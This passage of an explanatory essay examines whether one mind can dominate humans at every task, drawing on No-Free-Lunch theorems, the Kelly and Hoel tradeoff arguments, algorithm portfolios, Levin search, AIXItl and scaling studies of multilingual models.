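The theorem assumes a finite number of options and values. Wolpert and Macready note that this is always true on a digital computer, but *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that for functions of real numbers there is no such theorem except in a few extreme cases. The theorem also counts only lookups of new options, so a method that keeps no record of the options it has checked is not penalized for looking them up again.

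The only budget in the theorem is the number of lookups, which is the same for every method. Wolpert and Macready exclude measures such as clock time, and they ignore how much computation a method uses to choose its next option. A third searcher that opens all three boxes finds every coin in every arrangement, averages 1.5 coins instead of 1, and dominates both Follower and Contrarian. So even when every objective function counts equally, the theorem doesn't prevent a searcher with a larger budget from dominating one with a smaller budget.

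### When some problems are likelier than others

Counting every function equally describes a world without patterns, where knowing the value of one option doesn't help predict the value of another. In such a world, every search method needs about 500,000 lookups on average to find the single best option in a million, according to a formula in Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

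Now suppose that neighbouring boxes tend to match, so that the two alternating arrangements, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, never occur. If the other six are equally likely, Follower averages 7/6 coins and Contrarian 5/6. Follower also does at least as well as Contrarian on each of the six and better on two, so removing the two alternating arrangements has turned a tie into dominance by Follower.

Igel and Toussaint proved exactly when the tie holds. In the example, all methods tie only if any two arrangements with the same number of coins are equally likely. If we picked the probabilities at random, the chance of meeting this condition would be zero. If we instead chose which arrangements can occur and made those equally likely, 15 of the 255 possible choices would produce a tie. With four boxes, 31 of 65,535 would.

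Knowing that the world has patterns doesn't by itself tell us which method to use. If only the two alternating arrangements could occur, Contrarian would find three coins in total and Follower would find one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that a method does well only if it suits the problems it meets, and that the tie returns if we average over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to problems. He describes equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not claim that real problems are equally likely. He says that even scientists' habit of trusting theories that have predicted new data well rests on an assumption that nobody has formalised. But people rely on that assumption as much as machines do, so the lack of a formal basis is no reason to expect people to stay ahead.

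A method can suit a structured world and still be quite general. Yudkowsky gave an example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), after Chollet, an AI researcher, had cited the theorem to deny that general intelligence exists. One predictor of coin flips always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. Its estimate starts at 50% and comes close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips, but it would approach 7% just as readily for a coin with that bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate that a third of flips are heads. The fixed predictor is still slightly more accurate on the 73% coin, so Laplace's rule doesn't dominate it,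 but Laplace's rule loses little accuracy there by being more general.

### Hoel's broader principle

Hoel accepted that the theorem covers all possibilities without weighting them by likelihood, and said he did not want to rely on it directly. He took it as one example of a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that applies across evolution, learning and engineering. According to this principle, adapting a brain or network to do one thing implicitly handicaps it at something else. Relying on the broader principle protects his argument from objections to the theorem's assumptions, but leaves it without a proof, so the principle has to be tested against evidence.

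The evidence from biology is mixed. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* supports Hoel's analogy, reporting that nature seldom or never produces a generalist that beats every rival in every environment, at least for long. The stronger claim, that any gain in one environment means a loss in others, has less support. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization* describes a generalist and a specialist plant species grown at different sites and densities. In both species, the genetic types that did well in some conditions could also do well in others, and every significant genetic correlation in fitness between conditions was positive. The paper notes that a small genetic sample could have hidden some tradeoffs.

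Larger reviews have found similar results. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis in which studies often found little or no sign of the expected tradeoffs between individuals, and another that found a positive genetic correlation between survival and other traits. Unequal resource budgets may be hiding tradeoffs here too, but the results show that one organism can do better than another on several traits at once.

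*Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization* reports an experiment in which microbes evolved on galactose, fructose or a mixture of the two sugars. In the galactose group, some populations first improved on galactose without getting worse on fructose, while others did get worse. Later gains on galactose always came with losses on fructose. We would expect this if the microbes started below their Pareto frontier, where they could improve without giving anything up, and then approached it. No generalist evolved on the mixture, which suggests that the tradeoff at the frontier was strong.

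### Replies from 2017

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written in reply to Kelly and Hoel, accepts that no mind can be optimised for everything but argues that human brains are nowhere near the point where such limits matter. Brains must fit through a birth canal, run on scarce energy and shed heat. Cortical neurons are already so small that making them much smaller would cause random misfiring, and signals would take too long to cross a large enough brain. Evolution also improves brains only through small changes to existing ones, so it can get stuck with a poor design.

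Some of these limits, the birth canal and the shortage of energy, restrict the budget itself, and a machine need not share them. Others, noisy signals and leftover design, make the brain get less out of its budget than it could, which would put people below even their own frontier. The essay makes a plausible case for such waste but doesn't measure it. Its author also noted that mental abilities tend to correlate positively among people, which is hard to reconcile with Hoel's suggestion that they mostly trade off against each other. Here too, differences in overall resources between people could hide tradeoffs within each person.

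Another of the essay's points is that a machine could switch its tradeoffs from task to task. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person is stuck with the compromise, but a machine might turn each ability up when it needs it. In the earlier example, Alder has permanently split a budget of 12 units into 6, 3 and 3. A mind that could reassign all 12 units before each task would score 12 at each of arithmetic, navigation and translation. That profile matches the best fixed specialist at every task, so it is the *ideal point* for fixed minds on that budget and dominates all of them, including Alder.

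Switching has drawbacks, however. A mind has to store what it needs for every task, changing over takes time, and tasks that arrive together still compete for the same units. Switching helps more when more of the budget is computation that the mind can reassign, rather than memory or hardware that it can't.

The essay also argues that a machine need not excel at everything to be powerful. Its power depends only on abilities that help it predict and influence the world, and much of human evolution went into other abilities, such as getting along in a group. It also observes that human civilisation comes fairly close to Hoel's superorganism. People can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, while tardigrades can't do the same to people. This is a point about power more than dominance, since a tardigrade still survives conditions that would kill a person.

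Ed Felten replied to Kelly on the CITP blog that superintelligence could exist even if everything Kelly said about intelligence were true, because it only has to outperform people. It need not be unlimited or resemble a human mind. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. A reader objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder far better than those of intelligence. Our limited knowledge of those components makes it harder to check whether one mind dominates another, but it doesn't make dominance impossible.

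### Where the argument fails

Kelly compares a general-purpose mind with specialists in his first three steps, but with people in his conclusion. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a mind can be worse at each task than a specialist in that task and still be better than a person at all of them. Cedar, for example, dominates Alder, even though a specialist with Cedar's budget could beat Cedar at any one task.

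Hoel's superorganism involves the same substitution. It has to beat every species in the environment that suits that species best, which is like asking one mind to beat every specialist at its specialty. A machine better than people at everything people do would be more like an organism that is fitter than one rival in every environment where the two compete. The impossibility of a superorganism doesn't rule out such a machine.

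One mind can dominate another only if it has a larger budget or the other wastes some of its resources. Kelly's argument therefore also requires that machines have no larger budget than people and that people waste none of theirs. Tradeoffs alone establish neither premise, because they limit only how a mind can divide the resources it has.

Kelly came closest to supplying the missing premises when he argued that every dimension of intelligence must have a limit and asked why people couldn't already be at that limit. He offered no evidence that they are. His list of possible minds includes one like a human mind but faster, which he called the easiest to imagine. Such a mind could do everything the human mind it resembles can do, and would do better whenever time was short, so it would dominate the human mind.

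The conclusion that no mind can be better than people at everything is harder to dismiss if "people" means the best person at each task. That profile, the human envelope, combines the results of specialists who have each spent years on one skill, and no single person has it. A machine could dominate almost every individual and still fall short of the envelope on some task. Whether it does depends on how much larger its resource budget is than a person's and how efficiently it uses that budget, since a generalist with a large enough budget can beat smaller specialists at their own tasks.

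### What survives

The tradeoff remains wherever abilities compete for the same resources. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue from finite energy. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do them better. They think it highly unlikely that an AI that folds proteins and also folds laundry will beat a specialist at either task. They make an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialised part, a form of the switching described above.

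Yet Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns. They also regard people as specialists, and point out that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is poor at chess compared with a computer. If they are right, specialisation limits people as well as machines, so it gives no reason to expect people to keep a lead.

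Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, argued in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied by granting that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but maintained that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people, with finite time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two positions are compatible because Hassabis was describing what a mind could learn if its resources could grow without limit, while Goldfeder and colleagues were describing what it can do with the resources it has.

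The No Free Lunch theorem also gives some reason to doubt claims of unlimited generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses results of this kind to argue that any claim that a system can learn in general assumes a particular range of tasks. Nobody can therefore build a mind that beats all others in every conceivable world. But the set of tasks across all conceivable worlds is much larger than the set of tasks people do. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* describes an AI equivalent to a worldwide research community whose members all think a thousand times faster than people. Such an AI is compatible with the theorem, although most people would call it superintelligent.

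Hoel may also be right that specialists will often replace generalists, if they do a particular job better or more cheaply. But a generalist could still be better than people at every job, even if the jobs went to specialists. Hoel also hoped that specialists would outcompete any general intelligence. The "organic lunches" essay replied that people might not know which specialists to build against a mind they don't understand, and that a capable generalist could make better use of specialists than people could.

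In a later note on his essay, Hoel acknowledged that single AI systems had become good at many tasks, and he expected AI as general as a human mind within his lifetime. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible. Kelly's narrower prediction could still turn out to be right if people stay ahead of AI at even one thing they do, but we can't tell from tradeoffs alone whether they will.

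## How a larger budget can beat every specialist at once

To work out how large a budget a generalist needs to beat smaller specialists at their own tasks, we have to separate two claims about what happens when a budget grows:

1. For every mind on the old frontier, some mind on the new frontier dominates it.
2. A single mind on the new frontier dominates every mind on the old one.

The first claim requires only that extra resources let a mind do better at something without doing worse elsewhere. In the earlier example, Alder scores 6, 3 and 3 on 12 units, and Birch scores 1, 1 and 10. If the budget grows to 13 units, a mind that scores 7, 3 and 3 dominates Alder, and a different mind that scores 1, 1 and 11 dominates Birch. For any other mind on the old frontier, adding the extra unit to any one of its scores also gives a profile that dominates the original.

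The second claim requires a much larger budget. To dominate both Alder and Birch, one mind must score at least 6, 3 and 10 on the three tasks, which takes 19 units. To dominate every mind on the 12-unit frontier, including the specialists that score 12 on one task, it must reach the ideal point of 12, 12 and 12, which takes 36 units.

The same reasoning works for any budget. A mind that dominates every old mind has to match the best old specialist at each task, so it must reach the old ideal point. Conversely, a new mind that reaches the old ideal point does at least as well as every old mind at every task. For each old mind that fell short of that point, the new mind does better on at least one task, so it dominates all the old minds if none of them reached the point.

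### Eight abilities on a growing budget

Scores need not rise in proportion to resources. Suppose a mind's score on each of eight abilities is the base-2 logarithm of the units it spends there, so each doubling adds one point. An ability that gets one unit or less scores 0. With 1,024 units, a specialist that spends them all on one ability scores 10 on it and 0 on the rest. A generalist that divides the same budget evenly spends 128 units on each ability and scores 7 on all eight. The table shows what happens as the budget grows.

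| Budget | Even generalist, on every ability | Specialist, on its one ability | Minds on the 1,024-unit frontier that the generalist dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7 | 10 | None |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11 | Those that spend at most 256 units on any ability |
| 4,096 | 9 | 12 | Those that spend at most 512 units on any ability |
| 8,192 | 10 | 13 | All |
| 16,384 | 11 | 14 | All, with a lead on every ability |

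With 8,192 units, the generalist reaches the old ideal point. It ties each old specialist at that specialist's speciality and is far ahead on the other seven abilities, so it dominates every old specialist. With 16,384 units, it beats each of them at their own speciality by 11 to 10.

As with Cedar, dominance does not remove the tradeoff. A specialist with 16,384 units scores 14, three points more than the generalist with the same budget. The gap is log₂ 8 = 3 at every budget, including 1,024 units.

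With the smaller budgets in the table, a generalist dominates only some of the old minds. A generalist with 4,096 units dominates every old mind that put no more than half its budget into any one ability, and loses only to the more extreme specialists. A fairly modest budget advantage can therefore be enough to dominate other generalists.

The logarithm affects how far ahead or behind the generalist is, but not when it catches up. If putting more units into an ability always raises its score and nothing is shared between abilities, the generalist needs as many units in each ability as that ability's specialist used. Matching all eight specialists at once therefore takes eight times one specialist's budget. Adding a ninth ability would raise the total needed to reach the ideal point from 8,192 units to 9,216, so this kind of dominance requires a larger budget as the task set grows.

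Nobody knows which performance curve fits AI in general. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider curves ranging from one where capabilities grow by a steady amount only if computation grows exponentially, as in the example, to one where they grow in proportion to computation. They conservatively estimate that effective compute, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an eightfold increase takes about 11 months.

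### When abilities share resources

The budget needed is much smaller if abilities overlap. Suppose each of the eight specialists uses 90% of its budget for things that all of them need, such as memory or understanding language, and 10% for its own speciality. A mind that matches all eight needs the common part only once, plus the eight special parts, so it needs 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.7 times one specialist's budget, or about 1,741 units instead of 8,192.

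In general, if *d* specialists have equal budgets and a fraction *s* of each can be shared, one mind needs *s* + *d*(1 − *s*) times a single specialist's budget to match them all.

| Fraction that can be shared | Budgets needed to match 8 specialists | Budgets needed to match 100 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 50.5 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| 99% | 1.07 | 1.99 |

Sharing also narrows the gap between minds with equal budgets. If 90% can be shared at every budget, a generalist with 1,024 units can match specialists with about 602 units each (1,024/1.7). It scores about 9.2 on every ability instead of 7, only 0.8 points below a specialist with 1,024 units.

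The calculation assumes that one shared part serves every speciality as well as a dedicated one would. If a translator and a navigator need different kinds of memory, a shared memory will suit at least one of them less well. The budget needed to beat every specialist will then be larger than calculated, and it has to be measured.

### Running programs side by side

The eight-ability generalist also has to identify which ability a task requires. We can avoid this by running *k* programs side by side on *k* times the budget and keeping the best answer. If we can tell which answer is best, the combination does at least as well on every task as each of the *k* programs.

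Computer scientists call such a combination an algorithm portfolio. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) introduced the term in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*. They adapted ideas about risk from economics, where an investor spreads money over several assets, and described the combined programs as "unequivocally preferable" to any of their components.

Combining different programs helps only if none of them dominates. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, Gomes and Selman (2013) tested search methods on the puzzle of completing a square grid so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. In many cases one method was more likely than any other to finish within any given number of steps, so mixing methods could not help. But on empty 20-by-20 grids, one method was better at finding solutions quickly and another was better in long searches.

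The best use of the extra processors then depended on how many there were. With two, it was to run two copies of the method that did better in long searches. With five, three different mixtures were undominated, and those with lower average times had more variable times. With 20, the best choice was 20 copies of the method that sometimes finished quickly, because at least one copy was likely to do so. A larger budget can therefore help even if it only allows more runs of the same program.

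Portfolios have done very well on SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. At a 2011 competition, ppfolio won 11 medals by running existing SAT programs in parallel. According to CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, using ppfolio is essentially equivalent to typing the names of five programs on one line, and those programs deserve the medals. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) report that ppfolio and another portfolio system, 3S, together won seven gold and 16 other medals in the competition's 18 categories.

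A portfolio can also save resources by predicting which program will do best. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe a system that first runs two programs briefly to solve easy problems. If a problem remains unsolved, the system measures its features, predicts how long each program would take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. On a mixed set of problems, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, while the best single program took 389. It also solved 20% more problems within the 20-minute time limit.

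If each problem counts as a task, the ideal point for a collection of SAT programs is the profile of an imaginary selector that always picks the fastest program. Xu, Hutter and colleagues call this selector the virtual best solver and use it as an upper limit on what any real selector could achieve. SATzilla falls short of that limit because its predictions take time and are sometimes wrong. Running all the programs in parallel comes close to the limit without any predictions, but requires a separate processor for each program.

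### Recognising the best answer

These portfolios work because computers can check the answers. If a SAT program reports that a formula can be true, we can check by substituting the values it found for the variables. Gomes and Selman considered only methods that either return a correct solution or show that none exists, so a portfolio could safely accept the first answer.

The extra budget may not help without a way to recognise the best answer. Suppose there are eight kinds of question and eight specialists, each always right about one kind and always wrong about the others. A portfolio that runs all eight and picks an answer at random is right one time in eight. Any single specialist does equally well on an even mixture of questions, using an eighth of the budget. On each specialist's own kind of question, the portfolio does much worse than that specialist. If the seven wrong answers agreed,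 a majority vote would be wrong every time.

The portfolio needs either a way to check the programs' answers or a reason to trust the confidence they report. If it chose answers by reported confidence alone, a program that always reported complete confidence would win every time.

If we can check solutions, we can in principle search for one by running every possible program. Leonid Levin devised a search of this kind, which Marcus Hutter explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). Levin search gives a program that is *l* bits long a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the available time and checks whatever it outputs. If that program can find and check a solution in *T* steps, Levin search takes at most about 2ˡ*T* steps.

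A simpler version can handle infinitely many programs by running the first on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on. The third program gets one step in eight. If that program needs 100 steps to solve a problem, the search will take at most about 800, and less if another program solves it sooner.

Levin search therefore takes longer than any specialist by at most a factor that depends on the length of the specialist's program. A computer 2ˡ times as fast could use it to match every program of up to *l* bits on every problem with a checkable solution.

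### AIXItl: choosing among programs that cannot overrate themselves

In many tasks, such as chess or investing, an agent can't check whether an action is good when it acts, and may find out only much later. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) extended the side-by-side construction to agents that act repeatedly in an unknown environment and try to maximize their reward.

AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Hutter thought that one could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this is impossible in general, partly because two actions may be exactly tied. They also showed that a computer can produce such guesses for an agent whose expected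 reward is within a small chosen margin of the best.

AIXItl is a computable substitute for AIXI. It competes only with programs that are at most *l* bits long and use at most *t* steps per cycle, where a cycle is one action and the environment's response. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and a *rating*, which is its estimate of the reward it would collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating.

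To prevent programs from winning with inflated ratings, Hutter admits only those with a mathematical proof that, in every cycle and after every possible history of actions and responses, the program's rating is no higher than its true expected reward. AIXItl can't calculate the true expected reward itself, because that quantity is uncomputable.

In condensed form, the algorithm works as follows:

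1. Generate every string of a chosen length, *l*ₚ bits, and find those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs these proofs are about.
2. Discard every program longer than *l* bits.
3. In any cycle where a program fails to answer within *t* steps, stop it and set its rating to zero.
4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
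6. Add the action and the environment's response to the history, and go back to step 4.

To state what AIXItl achieves, Hutter defined an *effective intelligence order relation*. One program is effectively at least as intelligent as another if its rating is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. In symbols, *p* ⪰ᶜ *p′* when *w*ₖ ≥ *w′*ₖ for every cycle *k* and every history up to that cycle, where *w* and *w′* are the two programs' ratings. (Hutter also defined an order based on true expected reward, but it is uncomputable.)

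This is the dominance relation with histories as tasks and ratings as scores, except that it doesn't require a strict lead anywhere. It is also a partial order. Suppose only two histories are possible, and one program's ratings are 9 and 2 while another's are 3 and 8. Neither program ranks above the other. AIXItl would follow the first program after the first history and the second program after the second, so its ratings would be 9 and 8, and it would rank above both.

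Hutter's theorem generalises this example. AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as every program of at most *l* bits and *t* steps per cycle that has a proof of at most *l*ₚ bits. This is because AIXItl's rating after any history is the highest that any of these programs gives. Measured by ratings, AIXItl is at the ideal point for all of them. It runs up to 2ˡ of them in every cycle, so each cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ*t* steps, compared with *t* for a single program.

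### What the theorem does not guarantee

AIXItl's advantage is in ratings, which may differ from actual results. A program might act very well but take an unreasonably long time to justify a high rating, and AIXItl would ignore it. Hutter doubted that choosing good actions could be entirely separate from justifying them beyond a certain level of complexity, but the justification might not easily translate into an estimate of reward. Other programs may never overrate themselves but still be excluded, because no proof of this exists or the shortest one is longer than *l*ₚ.

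Another problem is that AIXItl may switch programs after one has steered towards a situation that only it can handle. Hutter compares this with taking over someone else's game of chess halfway through. The proofs don't prevent it, because they rule out only ratings that are too high. A program could give a justified rating of 10 in one cycle and a needlessly low 0 in the next. If the highest rating in the second cycle were 1, AIXItl would switch to the program that gave it, and might never receive the reward that justified the 10.

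*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) removes the fixed limit on program length, a limit that could be a problem in a universe of unknown size. Its variants can also use a broader class of models of the environment. These results concern what a computer could calculate with enough time, but don't make the calculation practical.

### How large the overhead is

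The factor 2ˡ is enormous for any useful program. It is about 10³⁰ for a program of 100 bits and about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for one of 500 bits, roughly one line of text. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* says that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ "do not even make sense within this universe". AIXItl also has to find its proofs before it can act, which takes on the order of *l*ₚ² × 2^*l*ₚ steps. A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program, so Hutter expected this setup to take far longer than any reasonable number of cycles.

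The multiplying factor doesn't have to be this large. Hutter's 2002 paper describes an algorithm for solving well-defined problems. The algorithm spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time, 10% calculating those time limits for the case at hand, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. It runs that program for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching to a better one if the search finds it. At worst, these runs add up to about four times the best program's time limit. Since they get only 80% of the total time, the whole algorithm takes about five times that limit.

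The full bound is

time ≤ 5*t*(*x*) + *d* × (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*,

where *t*(*x*) is the program's proven time limit on problem *x*, and *d* and *c* don't depend on *x*. If time limits are quick to calculate, the algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest provably correct program on sufficiently large problems. But *c* grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so such problems would be far larger than any that arise in practice. The algorithm replaces a huge cost on every problem with a huge fixed cost.

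Learning is a more practical way to reduce the overhead. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend Levin's result to AI agents built on language models, for tasks with checkable solutions. They show that the maximum speedup from training data depends on how much information the data share with the solution. Each shared bit can halve the search time. If the overhead starts at 2⁵⁰⁰, data that supply 490 relevant bits can reduce it to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The number of useful bits can't exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data, so adding data from a simple source soon stops helping.

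Genewein and colleagues also conclude that, in practice, giving brute-force search more computation fails in almost every domain except toy problems, and that even in chess the gains have come from better ways of narrowing the search. They add that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence.

Achille and Soatto also question whether brute-force success should count as intelligence. With unlimited time, a system could solve every checkable task without learning anything. They call such systems "savants" and argue that we should measure how much a system reduces its errors per unit of time or computation. By that standard, a mind with a larger budget may dominate every specialist and still be less intelligent than they are, if it reduces its errors less per unit.

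### Kelly's objection about real time

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly raises a related objection to the idea that a computer could reproduce human thought. He accepts that all general-purpose computers are equivalent if we ignore time and memory. But real minds have to act in real time, where two systems built from very different materials won't be equivalent. He concludes that only something very like human tissue could think very much as people do.

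Hutter's theorems don't answer this objection, because they assume that simulation is efficient. The 2003 paper assumes that one machine can simulate another in time proportional to the original's. The 2002 paper measures all programs on the same machine and assumes that this machine can simulate them without loss of speed. Neither result shows that a silicon computer could match a brain's speed.

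The objection does, however, increase the resources needed to reach the ideal point by an amount we can calculate. Suppose a machine is as efficient as a brain at seven of eight unshared abilities but needs 100 times the resources for the eighth. To match eight human specialists, it needs 107 human budgets instead of eight. A millionfold slowdown would be about 2²⁰, the overhead of Levin search for a program of only 20 bits. Emulation could therefore need far fewer resources than universal search and still need too many for any machine we could build.

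More hardware also can't always make up for slow emulation. Adding processors lets a portfolio run more programs without slowing down, but it may not speed up a thought in which each step depends on the one before. A machine that needs a minute to emulate one second of a driver's thinking will brake too late, however many copies of it we run. Faster processors would help, and Genewein and colleagues list faster thinking on better hardware as an advantage of digital minds. They also acknowledge that analog computation could in principle use less energy, which gives Kelly's argument some support when energy is the limiting resource.

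But dominance depends only on how well a mind performs, not on whether it emulates another. A machine can match a person's results by a different method, as Kelly's own example of the calculator shows. To rule out dominance, Kelly would have to show that on some task every method available to a machine is too slow or needs too many resources. He gives reasons to expect that different materials will suit different kinds of thinking, but he doesn't estimate the size of the difference for any task. Enough fast hardware can overcome a fixed disadvantage, but if the disadvantage doubles with each step in difficulty, the hardest tasks could stay out of reach even for a machine with a vastly larger budget.

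## Tradeoffs in trained models, and what added capacity does to them

How much larger a generalist's budget must be depends on how much its abilities share, which researchers can measure in neural networks. They train networks of one size on different mixtures of tasks to find out how much each added task reduces performance on the others, then repeat the experiment with larger networks. The budget consists mainly of parameters, tokens and training compute. *Parameters* are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and researchers usually measure capacity by counting them. *Tokens* are the pieces of text, sound or image in the training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. Many of these studies measure performance by *loss*, the size of the network's prediction errors, so a lower loss is better.

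### Adding languages to a model of fixed size

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the best-known tradeoff of this kind, the "curse of multilinguality", in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained networks to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text, using mixtures of 7 to 100 languages that always included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. They then tested the networks on XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

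Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially for languages with little text, which benefited from what the network learned in similar languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for all the languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

Conneau and colleagues then enlarged the networks as they added languages, lengthening the list of numbers that represents each token from 768 entries for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The 30-language network caught up with the 7-language one, but the 100-language network still lagged behind. They attributed this to its vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 word pieces, so 100 languages had to share what 7 had used. Extra capacity in one part of a network may not help if another part limits performance.

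### What four times as many languages cost

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much extra capacity and data a model needs as it takes on languages. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The formula they fitted gives the loss on one language as

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β,

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in that one language. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants.

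The two exponents on *K*, the number of languages, describe how the languages affect each other. The first, φ, is positive (0.11), so having a limited number of parameters hurts performance more as languages are added. The second, ψ, is negative (−0.04), so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also learns from others.

To serve *r* times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them, we can keep both fractions in the formula constant. We then multiply the number of parameters by *r*^(φ/α) and the tokens per language by *r*^(ψ/β). Four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, which is 32% fewer tokens per language. Training compute is then about 3.8 times as large (1.4 × 2.74).

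The alternative is to train four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages. The table compares the two options, taking one of the separate models as the unit. The last row assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token.

| | Four separate models | One model for all the languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters to store | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training tokens | 4 | 2.74 |
| Training compute | 4 | 3.8 |
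| Compute per token in use | 1 | 1.4 |

The combined model matches each of the four on its own languages, so it reaches their ideal point. Compared with keeping all four, it saves about 65% of the memory but only about 4% of the training compute, and running it takes 40% more compute than running one of them. How much the languages share therefore depends on which resource we count. In the earlier formula for specialists with overlapping needs, the savings correspond to sharing about 87% of the parameters and 5% of the training compute.

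The formula averages over languages that differ in how well they combine. Longpre and colleagues also measured how training on one language affects another, on a scale where zero means no effect. Pairs with the same script interfered less, averaging −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. One language can also help another but benefit little from it.

### Capacity, data and training time

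Adding languages to a fixed-size model could hurt its performance by using up its capacity or by leaving less training for each language. To separate these explanations, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of training per language constant in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*. Their models read text as images, which lets one model handle any script. When they went from 4 languages to 16 in a model with 86 million parameters, scores for the original four fell on all five benchmarks.

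A 307-million-parameter model trained on the same 16 languages more than recovered the loss, beating both the small four-language model and a small English-only model on those benchmarks. On GLUE, a set of English tests, the English-only model scored 78.7, the small 16-language model 73.3 and the large one 79.6. But the larger model had no consistent advantage in scripts that none of the models had seen in training. It did worse than every smaller multilingual model at working out the grammatical structure of sentences in those scripts. It therefore dominates the smaller models on the languages they shared, but not on a task set that includes unfamiliar scripts.

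More data does not necessarily make up for a lack of capacity. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained models of 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones, in up to 12 languages. The score was the share of possible corrections a model made, minus the damage it did. Across the ten languages on which the model was useful, the average score peaked at 0.316 with two training languages and fell by about 40%, to 0.191, with twelve. Each language kept its full data, so the total grew as languages were added. When Rahbar capped the total instead, the score fell by about 52%, so the extra data reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

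Some of that decline could still come from too little training. Each run had at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, enough for about 58 passes through the English data alone but only seven through the data for all twelve languages. Rahbar acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the effects of reduced training from those of reduced capacity. The experiment also didn't include a larger model.

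Capacity can also mean several things inside a network. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that multilingual models were consistently worse than single-language models at telling apart the meanings of ambiguous English and Spanish words. The multilingual models also split more words into several tokens and spread their representations less evenly over the available space. These differences, together with a measure of attention, explained the gap in scores better than whether a model was multilingual.

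A language model can represent a word or sentence as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied spaces that meet two conditions: each language has the same pattern of similarities between meanings, and each point is closer to its translations than to anything with a different meaning. They proved that, to meet these conditions, the number of dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so adding languages requires few extra dimensions.

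The construction takes the coordinates of each meaning and adds a few more that identify the language. The number of language labels that fit a fixed distance apart grows exponentially with the number of added dimensions, so thirty are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number that exist.

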